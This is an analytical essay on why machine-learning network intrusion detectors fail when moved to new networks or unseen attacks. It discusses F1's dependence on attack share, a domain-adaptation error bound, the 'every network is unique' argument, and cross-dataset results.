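Pure prior shift can greatly reduce precision but cannot reduce recall, so the 23.5% recall that Campos measured for XGBoost trained on the 2017 dataset and tested on the 2018 one must have another cause.

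### Why F1 cannot compare networks

How strongly F1 depends on the attack share is clearest for a detector that flags every flow. It catches every attack, so its recall is 1, and its precision is the share of flows that are attacks, *p*. Then

F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

A detector with no skill gets this score. The table shows it for the attack shares of the four datasets that Layeghy and Portmann used, alongside the score of the detector with 95% recall and 1% false positives.

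| Dataset | Attack share | F1 for flagging everything | F1 with *R* = 0.95, *F* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 4% | 0.077 | 0.868 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 12% | 0.214 | 0.939 |
| ToN-IoT | 64% | 0.780 | 0.972 |
| BoT-IoT | 99.64% | 0.998 | 0.974 |

On BoT-IoT, the useful detector scores lower than the useless one. A detector with an F1 of 0.5 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.75 on ToN-IoT is clearly better than flagging everything on the first dataset, but slightly worse on the second. F1 can still rank detectors on one fixed test set, where the attack share is the same for all of them.

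Switching to another summary of precision and recall doesn't necessarily help. Williams shows how to predict the effect of the class ratio on all F-scores, and on the "precision gain" and "recall gain" proposed in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (Flach and Kull, 2015). Reporting recall, the false positive rate and the attack share separately avoids the problem.

### Traffic that was absent from training

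Covariate shift assumes that a flow with given features is equally likely to be an attack on both networks. This assumption can't be applied to flows that never occur on the source network, because *Pₛ*(*y* | *x*) is undefined when *Pₛ*(*x*) is zero. The training data therefore don't constrain the detector's output for these flows. A newly installed application can produce such flows and cause false alarms. A new attack can also produce them, or it can produce flows that closely resemble benign traffic, in which case the detector has been trained not to flag them.

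A within-dataset test cannot measure how well a detector recognizes attack families that are missing from the dataset. Overall recall is the weighted average Σ *wₖrₖ*, where *wₖ* is the share of attack flows that come from attack family *k*, such as port scans, and *rₖ* is the detector's recall on that family. A missing family has a weight of zero, so the detector's recall on it does not affect the score. To estimate recall on unseen families, researchers remove one family from the training data and measure recall on it.

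In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) left attacks out of the training data of three published detectors for industrial networks: a random forest, a support vector machine (which separates classes with a boundary in feature space) and a recurrent neural network. Industrial machines repeat the same few messages, so anything new should stand out. The data came from a small gas pipeline system with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the 274,628 network packets come from attacks, which fall into 35 types and seven categories. Kus and colleagues left out each category in turn and averaged the results over five divisions of the data.

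The random forest's recall on malicious commands that change control parameters fell from 97.8% to 2.2% when that category was left out of training. Leaving out malicious commands that change a device's state lowered the neural network's recall on them from 90.3% to 6.3%. When attacks that use malicious function codes were left out, the random forest still caught 100% of them and the neural network 99.9%, while the support vector machine caught 54.1%. A function code is a number that selects an operation in Modbus, the protocol these devices use. Benign traffic never contained the malicious codes, and the reconnaissance attacks, which were still in the training data, also used unusual codes.

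A second experiment supports this explanation. When Kus and colleagues trained the random forest or the neural network on only one of those two categories, it generally recognised the other, but most other pairs of categories showed little transfer. Related attacks also helped within a category. Leaving one parameter attack out of training often made little difference, because the data contained another that changed the same parameter. In a group of three attacks that send false pressure readings, two used absurd values such as 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught these without training on them. The third kept mostly within the normal range, and recall on it dropped sharply when it was left out.

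Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly learned signatures of the attacks in their training data. That seems right for this system, though some unseen attacks resemble the training attacks more than others. A new attack is easy to catch if it breaks the same regularity as an old one.

The same experiment gives similar results on ordinary network flows. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and removed duplicate flows. He trained four detectors to separate benign flows from attacks: a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), a convolutional neural network and a transformer. He set each detector's threshold so that 1% of held-out benign flows scored above it. When the training data included all six attack families, each detector caught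 at least 99.9% of attack flows. The table gives the percentage of each family's flows caught when that family was left out of training, averaged over five runs.

| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed DoS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
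| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| **Average** | **76.2** | **40.2** | **25.8** | **22.8** |

All of these flows come from one laboratory network and were measured with one tool, so a detector can fail this badly even on the network where it was trained. A second network usually has different attacks as well, so a detector's failure there may not be due to the change of network alone.

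The averages depend on the weights *wₖ*. Weighting each family by its number of test flows raises XGBoost's average from 40.2% to 70.0%, because the two denial-of-service families are large and XGBoost does well on them. The botnet and web rows are unreliable because they have only 221 and 32 test flows per run.

Some results also varied widely between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port-scan flows in two runs and less than 26% in the other three, though only the random sampling and initialisation had changed. This is what one would expect if the training data do not determine how the detector classifies these flows, so that the result depends on random choices made in training.

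In Zaro's tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest averaged 83.3%, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. XGBoost caught every unseen password-guessing flow in that dataset, but only 4.2% in the 2017 data. The name of an attack family is evidently a poor guide to whether a detector will recognise the attack.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss most of an unseen attack. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans, yet fewer than 10% of port-scan flows exceeded the threshold. Most scored higher than typical benign traffic but lower than the most suspicious 1% of it, so an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of benign flows would miss them.

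The two anomaly detectors that Zaro tried, which learn only from benign traffic, were a poor remedy. At the same false positive rate, they caught on average 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows on the 2017 data. Benign traffic contains many strange flows, and an attack raises an alarm only if it looks stranger than nearly all of them.

Researchers disagree about which unseen attacks are hardest to detect. Zaro cites earlier work by Sarhan and colleagues in which detectors failed on attack groups whose features were very different from those of the attacks in training. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (2026) instead found that the attack family with the large drop in performance was the one hardest to separate from benign traffic, not the one most unlike other attacks. Both can happen, since a detector can miss an attack that resembles nothing in its training data or one that resembles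 benign traffic. In *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026) also tested classifiers on unseen attacks in two settings and examined how the number of features affected the results. They conclude that near-perfect scores lose value when new attacks arrive, and propose seven criteria for better evaluations.

### A bound on the error after a move

Can anyone predict the error on a new network without labelling its traffic? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a partial answer. Let *H* be the set of detectors that a learning method can produce, for example all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let *eₛ*(*h*) and *eₜ*(*h*) be the true error rates of detector *h* on the source and target networks. Then for every *h* in *H*,

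*eₜ*(*h*) ≤ *eₛ*(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

The first term, *eₛ*(*h*), is the source error, which an ordinary within-dataset test estimates.

The second term measures how much the two networks' traffic differs, counting only differences that detectors in *H* can express. Any two of these detectors disagree on some fraction of source flows and some fraction of target flows. Half of the divergence *d* is the largest gap between those two fractions over all possible pairs. If two detectors disagree on all backup traffic and no other traffic, and backups make up 1% of flows on the source network and 25% on the target, the gap is 24 percentage points, so ½*d* is at least 0.24.

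The third term, λ, is the smallest combined error, *eₛ* + *eₜ*, that any single detector in *H* can reach. If some detector in *H* works well on both networks, λ is small.

The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the detector with the smallest combined error.

1. If *h* mislabels a target flow, either *h*\* mislabels it too or the two detectors disagree. So *eₜ*(*h*) is at most *eₜ*(*h*\*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
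2. By the definition of *d*, their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½*d* more than on the source.
3. They can disagree on a source flow only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most *eₛ*(*h*) + *eₛ*(*h*\*).

Adding these up gives *eₛ*(*h*) + ½*d* + *eₛ*(*h*\*) + *eₜ*(*h*\*), and the last two terms are λ.

Estimating *eₛ* requires labels from the source network only, and estimating *d* requires none. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell source flows from target flows. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the estimated divergence is 0. If it separates them perfectly, the estimate is 2, ½*d* is 1, and the bound allows any error rate. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most useful classes of detector, and a weaker one underestimates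 the divergence.

The sample has to be large, too. With *m* unlabelled flows from each network, the bound that uses the estimated divergence has an extra term:

4√( (2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m* )

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the bound fails, and *v* is the VC dimension of *H*, a measure of how complicated its detectors can be. A linear detector with 43 features has a VC dimension of 44. With a million flows from each network and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.14. This calculation assumes independent flows, so the uncertainty is greater with real traffic.

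λ is the obstacle, because it includes an error rate on the target network, and nobody can measure that without target labels. Suppose two networks carry identical traffic but label the same 10% of it oppositely, perhaps because their policies on remote access differ. The detector receives only the features, so it gives each of those flows the same answer on both networks, and that answer is wrong on one of them. Whatever it does, its two error rates add up to at least 0.10, so λ is at least 0.10. The divergence is zero in this example, and no amount of unlabelled traffic would reveal the conflict.

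An upper bound does not prove that a detector will fail, even when every term is known. If the terms add up to 0.6, the target error could still be 0.01. Two networks may use completely different applications, which makes *d* large, but a detector that looks only for hundreds of unanswered connections can still work well on both.

A large λ does prove that a detector with low error on the source network will have high error on the target. Since λ is the smallest possible sum of the two errors, *eₜ*(*h*) is at least λ − *eₛ*(*h*). In the example with opposite labels, a detector with 1% error on the source must have at least 9% on the target. A different detector, trained on the target's labels, might make no errors there.

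A small λ, however, is weak evidence that a useful common detector exists, because the error rate counts every flow equally. If 0.1% of flows on each network are attacks, a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 0.001 on both, so λ is at most 0.002. This is true even if every detector in *H* that catches any attacks on either network also raises more false alarms than an operator can handle.

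## The argument that every network is unique

When λ is large, no single detector can have low error on both networks. Many security researchers believe that every network is unique and that a detector therefore has to learn each one separately. This amounts to expecting a large λ for almost any two networks. Papers on intrusion detection often give the uniqueness claim one sentence and a citation, usually to the same 2010 paper.

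### How the claim developed

In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few operators used anomaly detectors after years of research on them. One reason, they wrote, was the diversity of traffic. Bandwidth, connection lengths and the mix of applications show "immense variability", which they said makes them unpredictable over periods of seconds to hours. But that passage describes variation within a single network, and they added that traffic looks steadier over hours or days.

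Sommer and Paxson discuss differences between networks separately, in a passage about security policy. Activity that is fine at a university may be forbidden in a company, and even departments of one organisation may have different rules. The rules can also be vague. A site might tolerate peer-to-peer file sharing as long as the volume stays low and nobody shares anything inappropriate. Sommer and Paxson thought it natural for an anomaly detector to learn such rules from local traffic, but wanted researchers to show that it does.

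Amit, Matherly and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* that the i.i.d. assumption does not hold in security because attackers release many variants of one malicious program and machines in the same part of a network resemble each other, so samples are not independent. Amit and colleagues treated differences between organisations as a separate problem, noting that threats and network behaviour vary with an organisation's scale, culture and location.

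*The Role of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Apruzzese, Laskov and colleagues, 2022) states that every network is unique when explaining why a company can't simply buy a trained detector. A phishing website is malicious wherever someone opens it, so different customers can use the same phishing detector. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that network detectors are harder to transfer because behaviour that is malicious on one network may be benign on another. They also link this to the i.i.d. assumption, which they say prevents the reliable use of data from other environments.

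Three years later, Goldschmidt and Chudá listed properties of network data that interfere with the i.i.d. assumption, including differences between networks. They wrote that each network has its own users, topology (the way its machines connect) and internet provider, and that the same attack, launched with the same parameters, will probably produce different traffic on different networks.

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, agreed that every network is unique but held that malicious behaviour does not depend on the target network. For example, a machine infected with botnet software contacts its controller at intervals, whatever else is happening on the network. The researchers therefore recommended training a detector on benign traffic from the network it will protect and attack traffic from elsewhere.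 They advised against moving a trained model from one network to another.

### The argument in four steps

None of these papers sets out the whole argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Networks differ in their users, topology, applications and policies.
2. These differences show in the features that a detector uses.
3. They change which flows count as attacks, or they move benign flows across the detector's decision boundary.
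4. A detector trained elsewhere will therefore fail, so training has to be local.

The argument's first step, that networks differ, is hard to dispute. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Researchers log in to the centre's computers from all over the world, so a login from abroad is weak evidence of a stolen account. The centre also hosts websites for partner organisations on its own machines. One of its rules treats an outside domain name on an internal address as a sign of a compromised machine, and the partner websites set off most of that rule's 1.4 million harmless alerts. The same rule might work well at a company without such partners.

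Any two networks differ in some way, as do any two hospitals or cars. The argument that every network is unique depends on whether those differences affect the features a detector uses and then change the correct classification.

### Do the differences reach the features?

Apruzzese and colleagues describe a flow record as a function of what the two machines did, the characteristics of the network (such as its bandwidth, usual protocols and periodic services), and the settings of the flow exporter. A clean test of the network's effect would change the network and keep the machines' behavior and the exporter settings fixed.

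Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, came close to this by simulating an industrial control system, in which computers run machinery by exchanging messages at regular intervals. They kept the industrial process the same but replaced the cable with a wireless channel, first in perfect condition and then under heavy disturbance. The table gives the mean time in milliseconds between packets on three links, with the standard deviation in brackets.

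| Connection | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | 46.06 (0.37) | 46.06 (0.37) | 100.00 (0.02) |
| Wireless, perfect | 46.06 (0.37) | 46.06 (0.37) | 100 (0.12) |
| Wireless, disturbed | 45.97 (1.47) | 45.97 (1.56) | 100 (0.67) |

Under disturbance, the means hardly changed, but the standard deviation was about four times as large on the first two links and more than thirty times as large on the third. A detector that used only the mean gap, and not the spread, could therefore barely distinguish a cable from a bad wireless channel.

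Lenz and colleagues warn that the wider spread can trigger false alarms in detectors that rely on regular timing, but they give no alarm rates. For a rough estimate, suppose the gaps are normally distributed and a detector raises an alarm whenever a gap is more than three wired standard deviations from the wired mean. On link 1, it would accept gaps from 44.95 to 47.17 milliseconds. About 0.3% of gaps would fall outside that range on the cable, and about 45% on the disturbed wireless channel. On link 3, 62% of gaps would fall outside that link's range even on the perfect wireless channel.

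If the tolerance were instead fixed at 5 milliseconds, fewer than 0.1% of gaps on link 1 would raise an alarm on any of the three connections, but the detector would miss an attack that delayed packets by only 2 milliseconds. The same physical difference can therefore make one detector useless while barely affecting another, depending on how fine a distinction the detector has to make.

The simulation also raises a problem for local training. Lenz and colleagues point out that the quality of a wireless channel can change at any time. A detector trained on a plant's own traffic while the channel was good could still raise thousands of false alarms when the channel gets worse.

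### The same attack in two places

The wireless simulation concerns benign traffic. For attacks, the best evidence comes from Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), whose paper *ConCap* introduces a tool that runs an attacker and its target as isolated programs on a cluster of servers and records the traffic. To check that the traffic was realistic, they ran the same commands between two physical computers connected by a switch and compared the results for 12 variants of a port scan and 9 variants of password guessing against SSH, a service for remote logins.

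Every variant produced the same number of flows on the physical computers and on the cluster, but the number of packets often differed, most of all in the password guessing. In a repeated test of one variant, the physical computers exchanged an average of 30,935 packets over ten runs, and the cluster exchanged 13% fewer, an average of 26,960 over 100 runs. The standard deviations were only 37 and 354 packets, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the difference.

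The contents of the exchanges were the same. The extra packets were mostly acknowledgements, short replies that a computer sends to confirm that data have arrived. TCP, the protocol that carries these connections, lets a computer acknowledge several packets at once, and the two sets of machines did this to different degrees. Similarly, in some of the port scans, a web page of 10,918 bytes took eight packets on the physical network and two on the cluster.

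Goldschmidt and Chudá are therefore right that an identical attack can produce different flow features in different places. Packet counts and average packet sizes both changed. But the machines' hardware and software probably caused much of the difference, and these can vary as much within a network as between networks.

Verkerken and colleagues also tested whether the difference affected detection. They took benign flows from the corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and trained five kinds of detector on each, adding password-guessing flows from either the dataset or the cluster. Detectors trained on the dataset's version of the attack caught between 86% and 100% of the cluster's version, and those trained on the cluster's version caught at least 98% of the dataset's. The results were similar with benign traffic from a real home network of about 50 devices. In every case,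 the detectors flagged fewer than one benign flow in a thousand.

This supports the view that an attack can keep its recognisable features when it moves to another network, but the experiment covered only one noisy attack, launched with one tool at its default settings. The benign flows in the training and test sets came from the same network each time, as Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti recommend, so the experiment does not show how many false alarms these detectors would raise on another network's benign traffic.

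In another experiment, Verkerken and colleagues varied the network much more, running three recently published exploits under more than 320 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication. Detectors trained on the two public datasets caught less than 60% of the resulting flows, and in most cases less than 25%. But the exploits were also new to the detectors, and the published recall is an average over all the network conditions. Comparing recall between conditions would show how much of the failure was due to the network.

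### A scan that is only sometimes an attack

The third step is the most important, and it is usually illustrated with a vulnerability scan. A scanner connects to one machine after another to look for outdated or badly configured software. Attackers run these scans to find a way in, while security teams run them to find the same weaknesses first. If both use the same program with the same settings, the flow features may not show whether the person running the scan had permission.

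This is common in Yang and colleagues' data. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the supercomputing centre's monitoring system produced 14.4 million alerts. Blocked attack attempts caused 3.9 million of them, about 97% of which were for scanning. The centre's own authorised scanners caused another 194,518. Outside firms hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million, mostly related to one flaw in Log4j, which is widely used logging software.

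Security analysts call such alerts "benign triggers", a term Yang and colleagues take from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an interview study of analysts. The alarm correctly identifies a behaviour that has a legitimate local explanation. Benign triggers made up at least 49% of the centre's alerts in that period, while about 0.01% were connected to successful attacks.

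Yang and colleagues used the addresses of known scanners to separate authorised scans from hostile ones, but even the centre's own staff did not have a complete list. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. Another 384 internal addresses had triggered scanning alerts, and some belonged to scanners that other departments ran without properly informing the security team.

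All of this happened on one network, so the conflict over labels can arise without moving a detector, and local training does not necessarily solve it. Suppose security staff send 900 of every 1,000 scan flows on network A, while every scan on network B is hostile. A scan flow then has a 10% chance of being an attack on A and a 100% chance on B, which is concept shift. A shared detector that flags scans raises 900 false alarms on A for every 100 real ones, and one that ignores scans misses all the attacks among them on B. A detector trained only on A would make the fewest errors by ignoring scans, so it would miss the 100 hostile ones.

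This changes if we add a feature *a*, which equals 1 if the flow comes from an address on the site's list of authorised scanners and 0 otherwise. If the lists are complete, a scan with *a* = 1 is benign on both networks and a scan with *a* = 0 is an attack on both. The probability that a flow is an attack, given its features and *a*, is then the same on both networks. Only the mix of authorised and unauthorised scans differs, which makes this covariate shift. A shared detector could recognise the scans, and each site could keep its own list of authorised scanners.

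Under that arrangement, an attacker who takes over an authorised scanner would go unnoticed. A vague policy, such as tolerating file sharing in moderation, is also hard to write as a list. Still, the scan example shows that a detector needs local information, which is a weaker requirement than local training.

The third step can also hold without any change in labels, if benign flows on the new network fall on the wrong side of the detector's boundary. The disturbed wireless channel has this effect on a detector with a narrow tolerance. Other differences, such as a different set of applications, do not necessarily affect a detector that looks only for unanswered connections.

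### Faces, signatures and large networks

Whether an intrusion detector works on a new network depends on how much the features that separate attacks from benign flows vary from one network to the next. Every network can be unique and still be nearly the same as others in those features. Every face is unique too, yet face detectors work on people who were not in the training photographs, because faces share a layout and the detector uses features that differ much less between two faces than between a face and a wall.

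The comparison with face detection has limits. Whether a scan is hostile depends on whether the person running it has permission, while a face is a face whoever is looking at it. Attackers also try to avoid detection, which most people in photographs do not. But the comparison does expose a weakness in the usual evidence that every network is unique. Developers train face detectors on pictures of many people, whereas researchers often train an intrusion detector on traffic from one network. If a face detector trained on a million pictures of one man failed on his neighbour, the sensible conclusion would be that the training set needed more people.

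Shared signatures are a more direct counterexample. As Amit and colleagues note, a company that catches a malicious program can upload it to a public repository such as VirusTotal, so other organisations can identify it on their own networks. At least one form of detection therefore works across networks that differ in every way the argument lists.

Signatures can work across networks because a network does not alter the file it carries. Amit and colleagues class malicious programs and domain names as universal, meaning that they appear in many places, but explicitly exclude network activity. Flow features lie in between. The attacker's tool largely determines how many passwords it tries and what it sends, while the machines and the connection influence the number of acknowledgements and the gaps between packets. A detector that relies mostly on features determined by the tool has a better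 chance of working on other networks.

Sommer and Paxson, who are usually cited for the claim that every network is unique, also wrote that results from large environments usually transfer to smaller ones. This was advice on evaluation, and they warned against generalising from small environments to large ones. A large network probably carries most of the kinds of traffic found on a small one, so a detector trained on the large network meets less unfamiliar traffic when it is moved to the small one.

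A short calculation shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose that a fraction *w* of the large network's benign traffic has the same distribution as the small network's benign traffic. Let *F*_L and *F*_S be a detector's false positive rates on the large and the small network. *F*_L is an average over all the benign traffic on the large network, and this part alone contributes *wF*_S to it. Hence

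*F*_S ≤ *F*_L / *w*

If traffic like that of a small office makes up 5% of a university's benign flows, and the detector flags 0.1% of benign flows at the university, it can flag at most 2% at the office. Even at that guaranteed limit, an analyst could have far too many false alarms to review. There is no limit when *w*, the share of similar traffic, is zero, as it might be for a factory whose machines use protocols that never appear at a university. A small bank may also have stricter rules than a large university, even if their traffic is similar.

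### A weak and a strong reading

The weak reading of "every network is unique" is that good results on one network do not guarantee good results on another, so operators have to test a detector where they intend to use it. The strong reading is that no shared detector can work, so each network needs its own.

Most of the papers claim only something close to the weak reading. Goldschmidt and Chudá write that violating the i.i.d. assumption might reduce performance. Apruzzese and colleagues, in their overview of cybersecurity, write that transferring a network detector is not easy. Verkerken and colleagues go further and say the problem prevents plug-and-play detectors, which work as soon as an operator installs them. But a shared detector might still work once each operator has set its threshold and listed the authorised scanners.

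The weak reading is correct. It follows from the definition of the identical-distribution assumption, and the wireless simulation shows one plausible way a detector could fail. The strong reading needs much more evidence because it covers every possible shared detector. If a detector trained on network A fails on network B, this shows only that A's data were not enough to train one that works on both.

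A fair test of the strong reading would need traffic from many real networks, recorded with the same exporter and labelled by the same rules. For each target network, researchers would train three detectors with the same algorithm and features: one on all the other networks, one on the target alone, and one on all the networks together. They would set each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate on the target's benign traffic, then compare recall on attack campaigns absent from all three training sets.

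| Result on the target network | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The detector trained on the other networks matches the local one | A shared detector works here, contrary to the strong reading |
| It does worse, but the detector trained on all networks matches the local one | One detector can serve all these networks, but the others' data were not enough to find it |
| Both do worse than the local one | The networks may conflict in these features, as they do when λ is large |

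The last result would be the best evidence for the strong reading, but other explanations would have to be ruled out. The shared model might be too simple to represent several networks at once, in which case a larger one should close the gap. Or the conflict might come from missing information, as in the scan example, and adding each site's list of authorised scanners might remove it. If neither change helped, and the gap did not shrink as researchers added more training networks, separate detectors would be the reasonable choice.

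The number of target networks also matters. If a shared detector would fail on a fraction *q* of all networks, the chance that it succeeds on all *k* randomly chosen networks is (1 − *q*)^*k*. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten are still compatible with failure on up to 26% of networks. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at the same confidence level would take 59 successes without a failure. These figures assume a random sample of real networks, and the five popular testbed datasets are far from that.

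## Detectors trained on one network and tested on another

Labelled recordings of real networks are scarce, so researchers usually study transfer by training a detector on one public dataset and testing it on another. Detectors that score close to 100% when trained and tested on the same dataset typically score far lower on a different one. But the datasets also contain different attacks, often differ in the proportion of traffic that is malicious, and sometimes have features measured with different tools, so the size of the drop does not show how much the change of network contributed.

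Several groups had reported this collapse in performance before 2025. In *Investigating Generalized Performance of Data-Constrained Supervised Machine Learning Models*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on the attack classes of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and argued that models that score well on current datasets do not usually generalize well.

### Two networks, measured twice

Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, compared four supervised algorithms: a single decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates classes with a flat boundary. Their four datasets came from only two networks. CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are the original datasets. LycoS-IDS2017 and LycoS-Unicas-IDS2018 start from the same recorded packets but use a different exporter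 to turn them into flows, which corrects errors in the originals. Each transfer test trained a detector on data from one network and tested it on data from the other, with the same exporter for both.

The published average MCC is 0.946 within datasets and 0.294 across them, but the second figure is slightly too high. One of the 16 transfer results was negative: LDA trained on the 2017 LycoS data had an MCC of −0.153 on the 2018 version, so it flagged a larger share of benign flows than of attacks. The published average matches the individual results only if this value is counted as positive. With the correct sign, the average across datasets is 0.274, and the 2017-to-2018 average drops from 0.108 to 0.032.

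The table averages the four algorithms.

| Trained on → tested on | MCC within the training dataset | MCC after transfer | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 → CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.910 | 0.313 | 0.721 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 → CIC-IDS2017 | 0.914 | 0.402 | 0.744 |
| LycoS 2017 → LycoS 2018 | 0.984 | 0.032 | 0.593 |
| LycoS 2018 → LycoS 2017 | 0.976 | 0.351 | 0.752 |

Attacks make up 17% to 27% of each dataset, so prior shift explains little of the drop. Leakage through the random 80/20 splits within each dataset probably explains some of it. The transfer tests also use new campaigns.

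AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.70 after transfer, which is still well above chance, so Cantone and colleagues are too harsh when they describe performance as largely equal to chance, at least as an average. The detectors kept some ability to rank flows but lost more when they had to apply a fixed threshold. An AUROC of 0.70 is still usually too low to catch most attacks without flooding analysts with false alarms.

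LDA had both the best and the worst transfer results. Its best was an MCC of 0.604, when trained on LycoS 2018 and tested on LycoS 2017. Cantone and colleagues suggest that a simpler model overfits less. But LDA's average MCC after transfer was 0.29, compared with 0.30 for the random forest and 0.32 for XGBoost, so their results give this idea little support.

### Some attacks carry over and others do not

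Cantone and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each of 12 attack types, with ten benign flows for every attack flow, and reported the best of three runs. For seven of the types (four flooding or slow-request attacks, two password-guessing attacks and a botnet), 40 of the 112 combinations of algorithm and datasets had an MCC above 0.5 after transfer. For the other five (Slowhttptest, infiltration and three web attacks), no detector reached 0.5. Infiltration and the web attacks were hard to detect even within a dataset, which the researchers attribute to the small number of examples.

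Success often depended on which dataset was used for training and which for testing. FTP-Patator guesses passwords for file-transfer servers. Detectors trained on its attacks in CIC-IDS2017 worked very well on the 2018 data, but those trained on the 2018 data had an MCC below 0.01 on the 2017 data. For flooding attacks with the LOIC tool, transfer from LycoS 2018 to LycoS 2017 was nearly perfect. Scores in the other three tests were close to zero, apart from one LDA result of 0.62.

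The attack flows are highly repetitive. LycoS 2018 contains 105,550 flows from Slowhttptest, which ties up a web server with slow requests, but only 56 of them are distinct, even when every feature is compared. Every LOIC flow in LycoS 2018 has an average packet length of 140.571429 bytes, whereas those averages form three clusters in the 2017 data. The laboratories had apparently run LOIC with different settings. A detector trained on such data could learn the settings and miss the same attack under others.

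Slowloris, which holds connections open by sending incomplete requests, was the only one of 11 attacks whose features had similar distributions on both networks. Its detection scores fell by 39% on average after transfer, compared with 84% for the other attacks. This is what we would expect if detectors fail mainly because attack flows look different on the two networks. However, the comparison was visual and used only two features or two combinations of features at a time.

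Even with a single feature, detectors trained and tested on the same dataset averaged an MCC of 0.697 and an accuracy of 91.2%, compared with an accuracy of about 78% for labelling every flow benign. Across all the tests with 1 to 20 features, the average MCC was 0.839 within datasets and 0.149 after transfer to another dataset. In 11 of the 16 combinations of algorithm and transfer direction, the best result after transfer came from using only three to five features. Additional features probably helped the detectors fit details of the training dataset that were absent from the other.

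### Four networks with the same features

Layeghy and Portmann tested a wider range of networks. They used versions of UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT with the same 43 features, sampled a million flows from each, and trained seven models with default settings. The four supervised models were an Extra Tree classifier (which chooses its splits partly at random), a random forest, a simple feed-forward neural network and an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences). The supervised models' average F1 fell from 88% when they were trained and tested on the same dataset to 32% when they were tested on a different one.

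The table gives F1 in percent for every transfer. The last column is the score for flagging every flow as an attack.

| Trained on → tested on | Extra Tree | Random forest | Feed-forward | LSTM | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-2018 → BoT-IoT | 0.1 | 12.9 | 91.8 | 54.7 | 99.8 |
| ToN-IoT → BoT-IoT | 24.4 | 46.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| UNSW-NB15 → BoT-IoT | 94.8 | 7.6 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 99.8 |
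| BoT-IoT → CIC-2018 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 21.4 |
| ToN-IoT → CIC-2018 | 44.8 | 4.5 | 57.6 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| UNSW-NB15 → CIC-2018 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 34.9 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| BoT-IoT → ToN-IoT | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 78.0 |
| CIC-2018 → ToN-IoT | 62.3 | 30.3 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
| UNSW-NB15 → ToN-IoT | 73.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| BoT-IoT → UNSW-NB15 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
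| CIC-2018 → UNSW-NB15 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| ToN-IoT → UNSW-NB15 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.7 |

Only 14 of the 48 results beat the score from flagging all traffic. That comparison is unfair on BoT-IoT, where flagging everything scores 99.8% and even a useful detector can score lower. But the results are still poor on the other three datasets, where 14 of 36 beat that baseline.

Cantone and colleagues cite a study by Popoola and colleagues in which a detector trained on ToN-IoT had an F1 of 79% on UNSW-NB15. None of Layeghy and Portmann's models exceeded 0.4% on the same pair of datasets. The two studies may have averaged F1 over the classes differently, which would greatly affect the score on a dataset that is 96% benign.

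Three of the algorithms trained on BoT-IoT have identical scores on each target, to two decimal places. A sample of a million BoT-IoT flows contains about 3,600 benign ones, so a detector could do well on that dataset by flagging nearly every flow, and might then do the same on other networks. The score of 22.3% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fits this explanation, since it is close to the 21.4% that a detector would get by flagging every flow.

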